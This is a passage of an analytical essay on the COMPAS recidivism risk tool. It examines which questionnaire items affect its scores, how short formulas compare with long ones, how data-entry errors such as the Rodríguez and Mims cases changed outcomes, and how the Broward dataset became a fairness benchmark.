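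Later documents don't settle it. Karp read the 2019 edition and found no questions about friends or attitudes among the factors it lists for either score, but thought the wording too vague to be sure. equivant says COMPAS considers "known association with other criminals" but doesn't specify whether it does so in a risk score or a needs scale. A defendant therefore can't find out whether his friends' arrests raise his own risk score.

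On either account, the two scores together use between 42 and 49 items, so about two thirds of the form has no effect on them. In New York, the full form had 95 questions, and 22 of them were enough to produce the violence, recidivism and substance abuse scores, according to *Revised Guidance for the New York Correctional Offender Management Profiling* (2008), from the state's Division of Probation and Correctional Alternatives. The division still preferred the full form for new probationers because it gave a deeper assessment and a fuller case plan, but it did not argue that the extra 73 questions improved the forecasts.

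### What the other questions are for

Most of the remaining answers go into needs scales. The guide lists 18 descriptive scales whose items add up to 159, more than the form contains, because some answers count toward more than one scale. Eleven of these scales, with 91 items, are also used in a typology that matches each person to the closest of eight typical profiles and suggests a starting point for a treatment plan. The software also compares 37 pairs of closely related items to catch people who answer at random, which requires some repetition in the form.

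Northpointe's first argument for asking so many questions, made in its guide, is that risk scales should include things that can change, so that officers can measure progress. Someone's arrest count never goes down, so a man who finds work and stops drinking gets no credit from a score based on age and arrests. But Northpointe only partly follows its own advice. Later in the same guide it describes the risk scores as generally based on static information, and the 2019 edition, which Karp quotes, refers to "limited use of dynamic variables". Even the vocational scale includes items that cannot change, such as expulsion from school.

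Treatment planning is a better argument for the long form. Northpointe compares the assessor to a doctor who asks about symptoms and history and runs tests before making a diagnosis. The needs scales come with sample goals, which even an accurate forecast can't supply. For example, a person who scores high for residential instability might agree to draw up a budget that covers rent.

Northpointe also sees the form's breadth as an advantage. It cites a 2010 study of California prisoners that matched nine of the ten scales in the revised Level of Service Inventory (LSI-R) to COMPAS scales, and COMPAS has 14 more. When the researchers tested people twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88 on average for the COMPAS scales and 0.64 for the LSI-R scales. Several questions on a topic tend to give a steadier result than one, which is a reason to doubt Rudin and colleagues' suggestion that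 one or two per treatment programme would be enough. But the study compared two long forms, so it did not test that suggestion.

Northpointe suggests that a probation office could score its whole caseload for risk and then give the full assessment only to people at moderate or high risk. The New York division had a similar rule for some cases, under which officers stopped after 22 questions if the scores were below 5 and otherwise went on to a set of 39. About 40 percent of the norm group is low risk on any one score, so screening people first could spare up to that share of them most of the form.

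### The disputed questions

Critics object to five groups of questions, and it matters a good deal which of them can change a risk score:

| Topic | What the form asks | Does it count towards a risk score? |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Whether it is hard to find a job above the minimum wage | Very likely, through the vocational and educational scale |
| Friends | How many have been arrested, jailed or in a gang | Possibly the general score |
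| Relatives | Whether parents, brothers or sisters have been arrested or jailed | Apparently not |
| Money | Trouble paying bills, worry about getting by | Apparently not |
| Beliefs | Whether a hungry person has a right to steal | Apparently not |

The minimum wage question, which Rudin and colleagues call a direct proxy for socioeconomic status, matters most. Northpointe writes in the guide that a high score on the vocational and educational scale "represents a lack of resources". That scale is an input to the violent score, so two men with the same ages and the same record can get different violent scores because one can find only minimum-wage work.

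The scale may still predict something. Northpointe tested eleven needs scales on 6,485 California prisoners about to leave on parole, to see which were associated with a return to prison for breaking parole rules. The association was strongest for the vocational scale. Each extra decile went with a rate of return 11 percent higher, so the rate in the top decile was about 2.6 times that in the bottom one. For family criminality, the increase was 4 percent per decile, and the top decile's rate was about 1.4 times the bottom's. But Northpointe tested the scales one at a time, so the results don't show that any of them improves on a prediction from age and arrests. Breaking a parole rule is also not the same as committing a crime, and a person without money or a stable address may find the rules harder to keep.

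Evidence for the attitude questions is weaker. Northpointe concedes in the guide that researchers don't agree on which attitudes are most useful for prediction. Among the same California prisoners, scores for criminal attitudes had almost no correlation (0.03) with the number of past arrests. In the 2010 study, their correlation with the LSI-R's attitude scale was only 0.20, so the two scales seem to measure mostly different things, though both are sold as measures of criminal attitudes.

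Karp goes further and argues that questions about attitudes and associates make risk tools less accurate and raise constitutional problems. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not bring up a murderer's membership of a white supremacist prison gang at sentencing when it had nothing to do with the crime. Karp reasons that general risk tools fail the same test because their questions about beliefs have no connection to the offence, even if a belief is just one factor among many. Karp objects to questions about relatives' arrests under equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified differences in treatment, and compares the practice to punishing people for their kin. Karp thinks the Constitution gives people less protection against questions about friends.

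equivant could reply that COMPAS keeps beliefs and relatives out of its risk scores. But judges see the needs scales too. On a sample report that Karp reproduces, the heading is "Risk Assessment", the needs bars carry labels such as "probable", and no note explains that they are not forecasts. Some Wisconsin lawyers and judges have read them as forecasts. In a passage from a 2014 case, the speaker takes high needs as something "you can use … to determine and attempt to predict criminal behavior". An answer that never enters the formula can still reach the sentence this way.

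The form also intrudes on people's privacy, including that of relatives who never agreed to it. The New York division restricted the answers to the probation department and the sentencing court unless a law or a judge allowed more. It also told officers to assure people that answering honestly benefits them. Under Northpointe's printed formula, that isn't always true, because a man who admits that he has no job and no skills raises his violent recidivism score.

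### Does more information predict better?

A court might accept some of these drawbacks if the longer form produced clearly better forecasts. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether it does in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), the study that prompted equivant's remark about six inputs.

Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's Broward file and recruited 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. After each description, they predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years and then learned whether they were right. The typical participant was right about 63 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time on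 the same defendants. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority's prediction was right 67 percent of the time. A second group of 400, who also knew the defendants' race, did about as well.

Dressel and Farid then fitted their own formulas to all 7,214 people in the file:

| Forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
| Logistic regression on seven facts | 66.6% |
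| A more flexible method (support vector machine) on the same seven | 65.2% |
| COMPAS | 65.4% |

The two-fact formula also reproduced the racial gap. Among people who were not arrested again, it wrongly flagged about 46 percent of black defendants and 25 percent of white ones, almost the same rates as COMPAS.

equivant made three objections. It was right that Dressel and Farid had misdescribed COMPAS as a formula with 137 inputs. The comparison is really between two inputs and six, which makes the result less startling, but the other four still added nothing that anyone could measure.

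It also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their formula on the same people, which would make the formula look more accurate than it was. They had fitted it to a random 80 percent of the file, tested it on the rest and averaged the results of 1,000 such splits, and a formula with two weights can hardly memorise thousands of cases. The objection does hold in one respect, because they fitted the formula to defendants from Broward, where they also tested it, whereas Northpointe had developed COMPAS elsewhere.

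Finally, equivant welcomed the tie because a crowd's pooled judgement is hard to beat and COMPAS had matched it. This is a fair defence of the score's accuracy, but it doesn't explain why a court should pay for a long form to get that accuracy.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because Dressel and Farid used the file with ProPublica's cutoff error. On that file, predicting that nobody would be arrested would have been right 55 percent of the time. Without the 998 people Barenstein identified, that prediction is right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS only about 66 percent. By AUC, which the base rate doesn't affect, the crowd and COMPAS also performed about equally, at 0.71 and 0.70.

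### A rule short enough to memorise

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018) went for the shortest rule they could find. Their method, CORELS, searches for a list of if-then rules that minimises

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ sets how much each extra rule must improve accuracy. At 0.005, for example, the search adds a rule only if it corrects more than half a percent of all predictions. On the Broward data, this produced the rule in Rudin and colleagues' rejoinder, which predicts a new arrest for men of 19 or 20, people of 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. (Other versions have slightly wider age bands, 18 to 20 and 21 to 23.) The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, and its faults are easy to see. It flags a 20-year-old man with a clean record and a 60-year-old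 whose four shoplifting arrests are decades old, and it gives no probabilities. Rudin, who helped to develop CORELS, does not recommend using the rule. New York would also have prohibited its use before trial, because pretrial tools there could not use age or sex, according to a footnote in Northpointe's guide.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) gave short formulas a fairer test by using records from both Broward County and the state of Kentucky and predicting six kinds of crime over six months and over two years. It counted only new charges that ended in a conviction. It compared formulas that a person can read, some of which fit in a table on one page, with machine learning models too complicated to follow. The complicated models were not significantly better on any of the twelve prediction problems.

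The readable formulas also beat COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which The Appeal notes does not use a questionnaire. Arnold Ventures, which backs the PSA, helped pay for the study, so the funding did not favour that result. But Wang and colleagues tested their formulas on the same places and outcomes they had fitted them to, an advantage the two existing tools lacked. A formula did worse when they moved it from one place to the other. They recommend building a separate formula for each place and updating it. The study therefore supports local formulas at least as much as short ones, although a short formula is easier to refit.

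### People, algorithms and extra facts

Dressel and Farid's participants read short summaries of six or seven facts and learned within seconds whether their predictions were right. These conditions were unusually easy, since judges don't get such short summaries and seldom get feedback so quickly. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment under the same conditions and got nearly the same result. In three other datasets, algorithms predicted better than people. The gap was widest when participants got no feedback, and algorithms also did better than people when the descriptions included more risk factors.

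In one test, on violent crime, people without feedback were right about 60 percent of the time and the algorithm nearly 90 percent. The outcome occurred for only about one defendant in nine, so predicting "no" for everyone would also have been right almost 90 percent of the time. People mainly erred by predicting far too much violence. That is a serious error in a courtroom, and a statistical tool of any length would help correct it. The study is good evidence for using a formula, but it does not show that the formula needs many inputs.

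The largest public test of how much skilled modellers can get out of a long record was a 2021 contest run by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. The institute released data on more than 25,000 people on parole in Georgia, with dozens of facts about each, and offered prizes for the best forecasts of rearrest. About 29 percent were rearrested in the first year. Forecasting a 29 percent chance for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.206. The best entries had an error of roughly 0.19, about a tenth lower, which is close to the 9 percent improvement from the two COMPAS labels in Broward.

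Giovanni Circo and Andrew Wheeler, who were among the winners, reported that the models they tried performed very similarly. The contest's fairness measure compared false positive rates for black and white parolees, and they also did well on it by keeping every forecast below the high-risk cutoff.

Adding information can even make a tool worse at its real job. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider formulas fitted to arrests when the aim is to predict crime. They show that a developer should leave out a fact that points one way for arrest and the other way for crime, once the other facts are known. Suppose two men have the same age and record but live in different neighbourhoods, with these invented rates:

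| | Heavily patrolled area | Lightly patrolled area |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new offence | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of arrest for an offence | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of a new arrest | 10% | 6% |

Adding neighbourhood to a formula that scores the two men the same makes it better at predicting arrests, but it then gives the less dangerous man the higher risk score. The COMPAS form asks about crime and gangs in the person's neighbourhood, but according to published accounts those answers go to a needs scale, not the risk scores. In this respect, Northpointe's shorter list of risk inputs is better than using the whole form.

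### Why accuracy levels off

One reason is that the answers overlap. People with many arrests also tend to have more trouble finding work, more friends with records and more drug problems, so each new answer partly repeats the earlier ones. In the simplest case, each of $k$ predictors has the same correlation $r$ with the outcome and the same correlation $\rho$ with every other predictor. The share of the variation in the outcome that they explain together is

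$$R^2 = \frac{k\,r^2}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.4$, which are invented but not extreme, the result is:

| Predictors | 1 | 2 | 6 | 25 | 137 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 4.0% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 9.9% |

The ceiling is 10 percent, and six predictors get four fifths of the way there. Real predictors differ in strength, and age and criminal record are among the strongest, so the gains probably level off even sooner. A question helps only if it adds information the others don't. Nobody outside the company has been able to test which COMPAS questions do, because ProPublica's files don't contain the answers.

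The other reason is that much of what decides an arrest hasn't happened yet on the day of the assessment. Suppose half of all defendants have a 30 percent chance of a new arrest and half have a 70 percent chance. A forecaster who knows exactly who is in which half will be right 70 percent of the time, and her AUC will be 0.70. An AUC like that of COMPAS could therefore mean a mediocre tool or a nearly perfect one predicting an outcome that depends heavily on chance. But when formulas with two inputs, six inputs and dozens of inputs all perform about equally well, better mathematics applied to the same kind of record is unlikely to add much. A new kind of information might, provided it predicts crime and not just police attention.

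### Three separate kinds of complexity

Arguments about COMPAS often treat a long form, a complicated formula and a difficult method of finding the formula as one fault. They can occur in any combination:

| Tool | Answers collected | Formula | How its makers found the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSI-R | 54 | Equal weights, added up | Items chosen by criminologists |
| COMPAS | 137 on the fullest form, up to 28 per score | About six weighted inputs, with age probably as a curve | Logistic regression, by the company's account |
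| Two-fact formula | 2 | Two weights | Logistic regression |
| CORELS rule | 3 | Three if-then rules | Exhaustive search with a proof that no better list exists |

The LSI-R has a fairly long form but needs only simple arithmetic. The CORELS rule uses just three answers and three rules, but finding it takes heavy computation. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2019) explains why short scores are hard to build. A computer has to find a score that uses few facts, has small whole-number weights that people can add by hand, and still gives accurate probabilities.

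A hard search takes developers' effort once, before anyone uses the tool. A complicated formula makes a result harder for the defendant, lawyer or judge to check. At every assessment, a long form takes up the time of the officer and the person assessed, and exposes that person's private life.

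## Wrong entries and who can correct them

A long form also gives staff more chances to write down something wrong. Rudin and colleagues count this among the main dangers of COMPAS. The 1 percent error rate they suppose is too low to put several mistakes on almost every full form, but it is a useful figure for comparing forms of different lengths. If each of $n$ entries is wrong with probability $q$, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the chances are

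$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-q)^n \qquad P(\text{two or more}) = 1-(1-q)^n - nq(1-q)^{n-1}$$

For an error rate of 1 percent, this gives:

| Entries | Where | Wrong entries expected | At least one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | CORELS rule | 0.03 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 9 | Public Safety Assessment (PSA) | 0.09 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 26 | One COMPAS recidivism score | 0.26 | 23% | 3% |
| 137 | Full COMPAS form | 1.4 | 75% | 40% |

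For 95 percent of full forms to have two or more mistakes, about 3.5 percent of entries would have to be wrong.

The 1 percent is only an illustration, and real mistakes probably come in clusters. If one officer in ten got 10 percent of entries wrong and the others made no mistakes, the average would still be 1 percent, but the errors would all be on a tenth of the forms, with about 14 on each.

Mixing up two people's records would have a similar effect. Larson and colleagues found this mistake in 3.75 percent of the matches they checked between scores and court files, but their sample was small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 5.5 percent. ProPublica made those matches, and nobody knows how often jail staff pick the wrong file. An officer who does so takes every answer about arrests, jail terms and probation from someone else's record.

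### When a wrong entry changes the score

About two thirds of the items on the COMPAS form don't enter either recidivism score, so mistakes in them can only distort the needs scales. A mistake in one of the other items changes the decile only if the item has enough weight to move the raw score across a decile boundary.

If an officer enters a birth year one year too late, the software treats a 30-year-old man as 29. His raw violent score rises by 0.07 on the age curve that Rudin and colleagues reconstructed. Deciles in the middle of the composite norm group are 0.2 to 0.3 points wide, so the mistake has roughly a one-in-four chance of moving him up a decile. His risk level is less likely to change, because only two of the nine boundaries between deciles also separate risk levels. If raw scores are spread as in the norm group, a rise of 0.07 changes the level of about 6 percent of people.

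If the officer mistakenly records a 25-year-old man as 35, his raw score falls by 0.69, or two or three deciles in the middle of the range.

Mistakes about age seem to be rare, since Rudin and colleagues found only a handful of people whose raw scores were too low for their age. But this check catches only people whose age the software had too high, and only if nothing else on the form raised their scores much.

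Shortening a form makes errors rarer but also makes each one count for more. Take a score that is simply the percentage of $k$ yes-or-no answers that go against a person. One wrong answer moves it by $100/k$ points, and at an error rate of 1 percent the total movement to expect is

$$k \times 0.01 \times \frac{100}{k} = 1 \text{ point}$$

whatever the length. On a nine-question form, about 9 percent of people have a score that is wrong by 11 points or so. On a form with 137 questions, three quarters of people have a wrong score, but typically by less than one point, and an error of 10 points practically never happens. If the aim is to avoid large mistakes, a long form in which every answer counts equally is the safer design.

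COMPAS has little of this protection, because most of its answers don't count toward the risk scores and age counts heavily. The CORELS rule has none, so if a clerk records four prior offences for a 40-year-old who has three, the prediction changes from no arrest to arrest.

### A nine-question form in San Francisco

The best-known harm from a wrong entry involved the PSA, a short public tool used by San Francisco's courts. A non-profit, the Pretrial Diversion Project, calculated the scores. Police arrested Lamonte Mims, 19, for gun possession on 4 July 2017. According to WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder* (2017), he was already on felony probation for breaking into cars. A week later Judge Sharon Reardon followed the recommendation based on his score and released him under supervision with regular check-ins.

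On 16 July someone robbed and shot Edward French at Twin Peaks, a popular viewpoint. Prosecutors charged Mims and Fantasy Decuir, 20, with murder, and both pleaded not guilty. According to NBC Bay Area, prosecutors said surveillance video showed Decuir firing while Mims was with her. Rudin and colleagues write that the released defendant "murdered a bystander", which goes further than the prosecutors' account of who fired.

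The wrong entry was the answer to the last of nine questions, which ABC7 News reported was whether Mims had previously served time under a sentence. The answer entered was "no", but he had served three months for violating probation on a burglary conviction in a neighbouring county. ABC7 wrote that Mims gave the answer himself. More likely a staff member made the error, since the PSA relies on records and has no interview. A friend of French's said he had died "over a one point error on a math test essentially". The head of the project wrote to the judges that the PSA would not have recommended release if the form had been correct.

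Rudin and colleagues cite the case as a warning about long forms, reasoning that if a very simple system can go wrong, a complicated one is at greater risk. The case is at least as good a warning about short forms, in which one answer can change the recommendation. In an article on The ALI Adviser, a site about the American Law Institute's work, Rudin concedes that such errors "are possible in any risk assessment" but emphasizes that secrecy makes them hard to find.

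The San Francisco case supports her point. The project could identify the wrong answer, work out the right score and tell the judges what the recommendation would have been. But openness did not prevent the mistake. Everyone at the hearing could have checked the nine answers against Mims's record, and ABC7 reported that the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer all saw the score. The defence had no reason to look for a mistake that helped its client.

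### Question 19

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery of a car dealership that left an employee dead. He went to prison for second-degree murder. By July 2016, after about 26 years, he was taking college classes at the Eastern Correctional Facility in New York, had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, and had not broken a prison rule in ten years. He had a job and a place to live arranged for his release. The parole board turned him down, citing among its concerns his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

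Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar who argues against trade secrets in criminal cases, told his story in the Washington Monthly in 2017, after he had written to her from prison. The score that hurt him forecasts trouble inside prison and is separate from the two recidivism scores. New York's version counts misconduct twice, once from the official disciplinary record and once in question 19, where an evaluator judges whether the prisoner seems to have "notable disciplinary issues". The staff member who filled in his form had ticked "yes".

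A prisoner who finds a wrong answer normally can't tell whether it affects the score, because the company keeps the weights secret. Rodríguez got evidence by persuading other prisoners to show him their results. One man's answers were the same as his except for question 19. Another man had also been marked "yes" on that question, and his score fell from 8 to 1 when staff reassessed him and changed only that answer to "no".

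Wexler's article contradicts Rudin and colleagues, who cite it but write that Rodríguez could not get the decision changed because he could not demonstrate that the error had affected his score. He demonstrated this well enough to convince the woman in charge of his assessment, who wrote to him that September that the answer "should be changed" before his next hearing. Nobody changed it. He wrote to lawyers and filed a formal complaint, but in January 2017 he faced the board again with the same high score. This time the commissioners granted him parole, telling him that he was still young enough to rebuild his life.

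The second board released him despite the score, so the score may not have been the only reason for the first refusal. If it was the deciding reason, the wrong tick kept him in prison about six months longer.

One answer can move a score from decile 8 to decile 1 because of the way COMPAS makes deciles. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, about 70 percent of the composite norm group have the lowest possible raw score, 8, on the scale for violence in the current offence. The software puts all of them in decile 1. A person with a raw score of 9 goes into decile 8, so one extra point turns a "low" into a "high". The guide has no table for the prison misconduct score, but if most prisoners have the same low value there, a single tick could have the same effect.

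If the formula had been published, Rodríguez could have shown the board the correct score himself, without collecting other men's results. A shorter form would not have helped, since a single question caused the error. After September, his score stayed wrong because no one had a duty to correct it, not because the formula was secret. The prison had the software, had agreed that the answer was a mistake and had already rescored another man.

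Question 19 asks for an opinion, so it is also odd to call a disputed answer to it a data-entry error. Rodríguez noticed that some men who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no". Unlike an arrest count, which can be checked against a file, an evaluator's impression can only be compared with someone else's.

### Violent records and low scores

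Rodríguez found his error while in prison. Rudin and colleagues looked for others by searching the Broward data for people whose violent recidivism scores seemed too low for their criminal records. They list 17 people under invented names, of whom six scored 1, five scored 2, five scored 3 and one scored 4. One person who scored 1 had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon and battery on police officers. Another, with 16 arrests, scored 2 despite a charge of attempted first-degree murder.

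They first say that they can't determine whether these scores are errors, but later argue that the scores "should be impossible" unless someone entered information wrongly or left it out. They reason that only the two ages can lower a score and that the effect of age hardly changes among older people, so nothing on the form could cancel out a long violent record.

Northpointe's guide gives another explanation, using a hypothetical 51-year-old with five arrests for violence and weapons. He scores only 3 for violent recidivism because of his age, his late first arrest and his clean record under supervision.

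The reconstructed age curve shows how much room this leaves. At 51 the lowest possible raw score is −4.19, and decile 3 runs from −2.5 to −2.2, so the man's record and his other answers must add between 1.7 and 2.0 points. The table applies the same 1.7 to 2.0 points at other ages, using the composite norm group:

| Age | Lowest possible raw score | Decile of the guide's man | Most that other answers can add if the score is 1 |
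|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −2.86 | 8 or 9 | Nothing |
| 30 | −3.21 | 6 or 7 | 0.3 |
| 40 | −3.75 | 4 or 5 | 0.9 |
| 51 | −4.19 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 60 | −4.43 | 2 or 3 | 1.5 |

The curve is nearly flat among older people, at a very low level. A man of 60 with five arrests for violence and weapons can score 2 with no mistakes on his form. If he also had steady work, he might score 1, since some of the 1.7 to 2.0 points come from the medium work and education problems of the man in the guide. For a man of 30 with a similar record, a score of 1 would be strong evidence of a wrong entry.

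The list doesn't give people's ages, so it can't separate these cases. Many of the people on it also have much longer records than the guide's man, which makes a mistake more likely. But Rudin and colleagues themselves concluded that the violent score depends only weakly on criminal record. If they are right, people with long records can easily get low scores, and the list is poor evidence of wrong entries.

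They also compared the scores with a machine learning model, which rated many people with low COMPAS scores as risky. The model was right about violent recidivism 84.1 percent of the time. In ProPublica's file for the violent score, 652 of 4,020 people had a new violent arrest, so predicting that nobody would have one is right 83.8 percent of the time. If the model was tested on a similar sample, its accuracy gives little reason to trust it over COMPAS when the two disagree.

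A man charged with kidnapping, with no earlier charges, scored 1. By Northpointe's rules this is not an error, because the formula ignores the current offence. Rudin and colleagues, who mention the case, worry that a judge may not know this and so may think the 1 accounts for the kidnapping. The guide tells officers to look closely at cases where the violent score and the violent record disagree, and to consider overruling the result. If an officer notices the conflict, this check would help in the cases on the list, and also for someone with no violent record and an unexpectedly high score.

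Outside researchers can look only for errors that make a score too low. Rudin and colleagues also saw many scores that seemed too high, but answers about work or drugs, which are missing from the public files, might explain any of them. So only the defendant, or someone with his form, can find the wrong entries that harm him.

### Would a second assessment give the same answers?

Researchers check answers by repeating the assessment, as Farabee and three co-authors did in their 2010 study of California prisoners. Northpointe's guide reports that the correlation between their two sets of results averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across the COMPAS scales.

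A correlation of 0.88 is high for a questionnaire, but many people would still change decile if they were scored again. If scores follow a bell curve, a person first scored in decile 6 has about a one-in-five chance of being in decile 6 again and about a 60 percent chance of being within one decile of it. The recidivism scores should be steadier, because they depend heavily on age and criminal record, which a second interview doesn't change.

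A retest also can't catch a repeated mistake. If a man hides his drug use both times, or his officer opens the wrong file both times, the answers will match. The guide's other measure, internal consistency, shows whether answers on one theme go together, not whether they are true.

For an item like question 19, the more useful test is inter-rater reliability, or how closely two assessors agree about the same person. *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a brief from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, warns that inconsistent scoring may compromise a tool's performance. Northpointe's guide has a chapter on reliability and validity, but it reports no test of agreement between assessors. It is also uncertain how much poor agreement reduces accuracy. *Effects of Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment on Reliability*, which compares hand and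 computer scoring, reports that no known earlier research had focused on the question.

Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. In *Reliability Gaps Between Groups in COMPAS Dataset*, Räz trained a model on the Broward data and added random errors to its inputs to imitate a careless assessor. The model's results were less reliable for some groups. This can happen even if staff make mistakes equally often for every group, because a wrong entry changes the risk level only for people near a cutoff, and some groups have more people there. The experiment used a stand-in for COMPAS and simulated errors, so it shows that such a gap is possible but does not measure any gap in Broward.

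Filling in a sample of real forms again from the records would directly measure how many entries are wrong, but nobody appears to have published such a check for COMPAS. The closest check comes from the San Francisco project that had scored Mims. The city's sheriff's office reviewed 22 of the project's PSA forms and found them 98 percent accurate, against a goal of 85 percent.

That figure is almost certainly the share of correct answers, not correct forms, because a single faulty form out of 22 would have lowered the share of correct forms to 95 percent. If staff checked all nine answers on each form, they found three or four mistakes among 198 answers. With 2 percent of answers wrong, about one form in six has a mistake. The project completed 8,134 forms in 2025, so at that rate about 1,350 people would have had a wrong entry. The goal was only 85 percent correct answers, which would leave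 at least one error in about three forms out of four.

In June 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials' (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) dismissed the review of 22 forms as too small, giving a margin of error of 20 to 21 percentage points and noting that samples of 300 to 400 are usual. That margin is right for a result near 50 percent, but too wide for this one. The review found three or four mistakes in 198 answers, so the true error rate is probably between about 0.5 and 5 percent of answers. The court is still right that the sample is too small, because that range means anywhere from 4 to 37 percent of forms could contain a mistake.

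The court decided to move the work to the city's Adult Probation Department, saying it had asked for years but could not get enough information to verify the project's results. By September the project had stopped taking new clients (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *S.F.'s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn't ready*).

An agency that uses COMPAS could run a better check without the formula, because it has the forms, the records and the software. A second officer could fill in a few hundred forms again without seeing the first answers, and the software could then score both versions. The comparison would show how often entries were wrong and how often the errors changed someone's risk level. For questions that ask for an opinion, such as question 19, it would show only whether the two officers agreed.

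## How the dispute changed the auditing of algorithms

ProPublica's reporters matched scores to later arrests, compared false positive and false negative rates by race, and posted their records and code so that anyone could repeat or correct the analysis.

### Software that compares errors by group

Developers have since packaged these comparisons as free software. Aequitas came from the University of Chicago in 2018, AI Fairness 360 from IBM in the same year, and Fairlearn from Microsoft in 2020. An auditor gives the program a file that lists each person's group, the prediction and what happened. The packages then calculate much the same quantities, but Aequitas mostly reports ratios between groups and Fairlearn mostly reports differences. For the black and white defendants in ProPublica's tables, with white defendants as the comparison group, some of the main measures are:

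| Package | Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | False positive rate ratio | Higher-risk labels among people not rearrested | 1.91 |
| Aequitas | False negative rate ratio | Low-risk labels among people rearrested | 0.59 |
| Aequitas | False discovery rate ratio | People not rearrested among those labelled higher risk | 0.91 |
| Aequitas | False omission rate ratio | People rearrested among those labelled low risk | 1.21 |
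| AI Fairness 360 | Disparate impact | Share of each group labelled low risk, as a ratio | 0.63 |
| AI Fairness 360 | Average odds difference | Average of the racial gaps in the two error rates | −0.21 |
| Fairlearn | Demographic parity difference | Share of each group labelled higher risk, as a difference | 0.24 |
| Fairlearn | Equalized odds difference | The larger of the racial gaps in the two error rates | 0.21 |

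By default, Aequitas accepts any ratio between two groups' error rates from 0.8 to 1.25. COMPAS therefore fails on false positive and false negative rates, the measures ProPublica used. It passes on the error rates among people labelled high risk and among people labelled low risk, which are closer to Northpointe's measures. The auditor still has to decide which of these results matters.

The software also doesn't check whether the data file is correct. Removing the 998 people Barenstein identified changes no defendant's score, but it raises the false omission ratio from 1.21 to about 1.27, so COMPAS fails that test too.

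AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn also include methods for making a model's results more equal across groups. A user can reweight the training data, add a fairness constraint while fitting the model, or set a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had estimated how much setting separate thresholds would reduce public safety in Broward.

### How the Broward file became a standard test

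Researchers who invent a fairness method need data to test it on, with a race, a prediction and an outcome for each person. ProPublica's Broward County file had all three and was free. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trace the file's popularity directly to the ProPublica article, which brought risk tools and the COMPAS data to the attention of computer scientists. The eight researchers, who included Sarah Desmarais, a commenter on Rudin and colleagues' paper, and Aaron Horowitz of the American Civil Liberties Union, argue that computer scientists should stop using the Broward data and similar criminal justice records as a general test of fairness methods.

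Part of their explanation is how computer science conferences work. Reviewers sometimes ask for an extra experiment, and authors may have less than a week to run it, so they use any free dataset that lists people and their race. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, later authors use it too, because reviewers may reject a paper that can't be compared with earlier ones. Reviewers check a paper's new method much more closely than its claims about courts.

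Bao and colleagues list four faults in the COMPAS data:

- Analysts turn the scores into a yes-or-no label at an arbitrary cutoff.
- The two-year follow-up includes arrests that came after the original case had closed.
- ProPublica followed rearrested people for longer than everyone else, which is the error Barenstein found.
- The file may contain too few high scores, because people who stayed in jail could not be rearrested and ProPublica left some of them out.

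These faults are not equally serious. Bao and colleagues support the first by noting that in Kentucky police rearrested only 26 percent of the people with the highest scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), so a label that implies "will reoffend" is usually wrong. Such a label would be wrong less often in Broward, where about three quarters of the people rated high risk had a new arrest within two years. The second fault matters when testing a bail decision, since a bail score should cover only the months before the case ends. But Northpointe designed its general recidivism scale to predict two years ahead, so the county's use of the scale is at least as responsible for the mismatch as ProPublica's follow-up. The fourth fault would tend to make a score look less accurate than it is, because it removes some of the people whom the score separates most clearly.

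Race is recorded less reliably than most papers assume. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which officers recorded people's race inconsistently for every group except people recorded as Black. The COMPAS file treats Hispanic as a race, so it records no other race for a Hispanic person. An algorithm that equalises error rates between the recorded groups may therefore not equalise them between people's actual racial groups.

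Even perfect data would not show whether a fairer score leads to fairer treatment, since judges can ignore the score and each court decides how to use it. After Cook County, Illinois, adopted the PSA in 2015, it recommended detention for people with the highest score, although the tool's guidelines rule out recommending detention. Bao and colleagues also found that some papers misinterpret the labels. One member of the team had reviewed several that treated a high-risk prediction as the good outcome, apparently because the data code it as "positive". Other papers count "granted bail" as the favourable decision, though many defendants can't pay and stay in jail.

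This criticism is strongest against researchers who claim that their work improves justice. Those who only test whether an algorithm equalises two rates can use imperfect records, but simulated data would work equally well, and Bao and colleagues recommend it when the subject of the data doesn't matter. They ask researchers who do use criminal justice data to work with criminologists, publish documentation for each dataset, and study how far errors in the data could change a result.

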